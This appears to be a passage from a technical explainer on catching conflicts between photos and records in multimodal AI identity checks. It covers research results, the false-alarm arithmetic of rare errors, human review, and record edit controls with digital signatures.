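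Conflict training also helped on NewsCLIPpings, which includes genuine pairs. In *CORE*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) labelled 14,000 fake news items with the two elements that clash and whether each came from the image, the text or general knowledge. Their training pushes the model's internal representations of the two elements apart. With this step, the small open model Gemma3-4B scored 83.5% on NewsCLIPpings, compared with 73.7% after ordinary training. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B scored 61.3% without special training.

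This kind of training could help a model detect that a record lists a red lanyard as blue, but not that the record gives the wrong name for an unfamiliar face.

### Describing the photo before reading the record

A developer who can't retrain a model can change when it sees the text. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) had the model describe a photo without the accompanying text. They then gave it the question, the text and its own description, and it produced a final answer. They used 499 pictures of unusual scenes, paired with false texts that described what people would normally expect.

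| Model | Photo and text together | Two steps, text shown from the start | Two steps, text held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

For the first three models, much of the gain came from answering in two steps, even when the text was visible throughout. Qwen3 did worse with two steps, whether the text was visible throughout or held back. The results also depended on which model wrote the false texts. On 100 pictures with texts by GPT-4o instead of Gemini, GPT-5.1's score rose from 68% with the photo and text together to 85% with the text held back, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 89% to 85%.

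The instructions for the second step told the model to prefer a confident description over text that contradicted it. That rule suited this test, where the photo was always right, but it would fail with an altered or out-of-date photo. A reception system could keep the two steps but tell the model to report the disagreement instead of choosing between the description and the text.

Software can also look for conflicts if it has access to a model's output probabilities. Pan and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B once with the image and once with the text, and compared the probabilities it gave for the next word. If they differed greatly, the software treated this as a conflict and steered the model towards the source its operator trusted. This could work for questions about lanyard colours, but a photo of a stranger doesn't show their name, so for the question "Who is this?" the two runs would probably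 differ even when the record was right.

### Declining to answer

A system can also withhold an answer when its evidence is too weak. Confidence alone is a poor guide, because a model can assign high confidence to a false record. Ni's detector therefore estimates both whether the caption is false and whether the evidence is sufficient to decide. It treats copies of the same report as one source, so ten websites repeating a rumour don't count as ten confirmations.

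Ni tested this on 5,400 cases made from 600 posts, with evidence that was intact, incomplete, contradictory or deliberately false. When the detector declined the least certain 20% of cases, it got 8.5% of the rest wrong. A detector that also declined 20%, but chose them using only its confidence, got 13.8% of the rest wrong.

The improvement depends on uncertain labels, since two people reviewing the same evidence disagreed 18% of the time about whether it was sufficient. Declining a fifth of all cases would also be a heavy burden at a busy reception desk. Ni suggests sending those cases to human reviewers with a list of what is missing, but did not test whether that would help.

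### Why most warnings can be false

Human review becomes harder when real errors are rare. Suppose 1 pair in 10,000 is wrong, and a check flags 99% of wrong pairs and 1% of right ones. Among a million pairs, the check would flag 99 of the 100 wrong pairs and 9,999 of the 999,900 right ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pairs | 99 | 1 |
| Right pairs | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The chance that a flagged pair is really wrong is therefore:

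99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%

About one flag in 100 is correct, even though the check is right 99% of the time. AIRD's published scores suggest that it flags 15% of genuine pairs and 97% of false ones. With the same share of false pairs, only about one of its flags in 1,500 would be correct.

Reviewing all 10,098 flags would take 168 hours at one minute each. Only 99 of the flags would be real errors, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag without looking would be right 99% of the time but would miss every error. Careful reviewers who recognised 77% of the real errors, as radiologists did with patient photos in the randomised study, would find 76 of the 99.

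When few pairs are wrong, catching more of them barely increases the share of flags that are real, while lowering the false alarm rate increases it a lot. If 100 of a million image-record pairs were wrong, a check that flagged all 100 would still produce 9,999 false alarms at a 1% false alarm rate. Reducing that rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, so about half of all flags would be real.

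A second check can have the same effect if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it has the same error rates and examines only the flagged pairs, it would confirm 98 of the 99 real errors and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so again about half of the remaining flags would be real. But if both checks compare the same two faces, the second may repeat the first one's mistakes and remove few false alarms. The photo lineups that preceded some of the mistaken arrests had this weakness.

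The receptionist could therefore ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the face match or the record. For example, the receptionist could call the colleague the visitor has come to see, using a number from a separate directory. Asking for the visitor's job title wouldn't help if it can only be checked against the same record.

The system can make contradictions easier to catch by showing both sources instead of one merged answer. For example, a message such as "The record lists a blue lanyard, but the photo seems to show a red one" gives the receptionist something specific to check. For names, the system can show the stored picture next to the camera's photo, though comparing the two takes longer than reading a single name.

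These calculations can also be too optimistic when there is an attacker. The 99% detection rate might come from tests on ordinary clerical errors, but an attacker can try many false records and submit one that the check misses.

### Controlling who can edit records

Edit controls prevent some false records and help reviewers decide which records to examine first. Suppose 5,000 of the million records changed last month, including 50 of the 100 wrong ones. Running the same check on only those 5,000 would produce about 50 real flags and 50 false ones. It would miss the other 50 errors, so the office would still need to review older records occasionally.

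For a staff directory, an office can require a second person to approve any change to a name or picture, ideally after meeting the employee. The office should also keep the old version so a reviewer can see what changed. Digital signatures can detect edits that bypass this process. When someone approves a record, software uses a secret key to compute a code from its contents, and any later change makes the code invalid. The office has to store the key outside the database, or an intruder could sign a false record.

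One signature should cover a record's name, text, picture and embedding. If each part had its own signature, an intruder could copy Hale's signed picture into Adeyemi's record, and every signature would still be valid. Signatures can't detect information that was already false when someone approved it, such as a picture that resembles two people.

An online shop that accepts listings from thousands of sellers can't restrict editing so tightly, but it can record who wrote each description and pass that information to the model with the text. Otherwise, the model can't distinguish the shop's own product data from a stranger's claim.

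The remedies cover different changes:

| Remedy | Image changed | Record changed | Link changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted reference data, searched by image and name | Catches a photo of the wrong person | Catches wrong names and swapped pictures; other facts only if the reference data includes them | Catches look-alikes that the matcher can tell apart |
| Conflict training, or describing the photo first | Catches visible details that contradict the record | Catches false visible details, but not a false job title | Catches a wrong record only if it describes someone who looks different |
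| Declining to answer | Helps when the evidence is visibly weak or contradictory | Same | Same |
| Showing both sources | Catches differences that a person can see | Catches false visible details | Catches a wrong person if the record has a genuine picture |
| Independent evidence | Can expose an impostor | Catches only the facts that someone checks | Catches a wrong name |
| Edit controls and signatures | No effect on the camera's photo | Catch unauthorised changes | Catch altered pictures and embeddings, but not look-alikes |

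Even a trusted reference picture would not expose a visitor who holds up a good print of Adeyemi's face. The receptionist would need to notice the print or ask for independent evidence.
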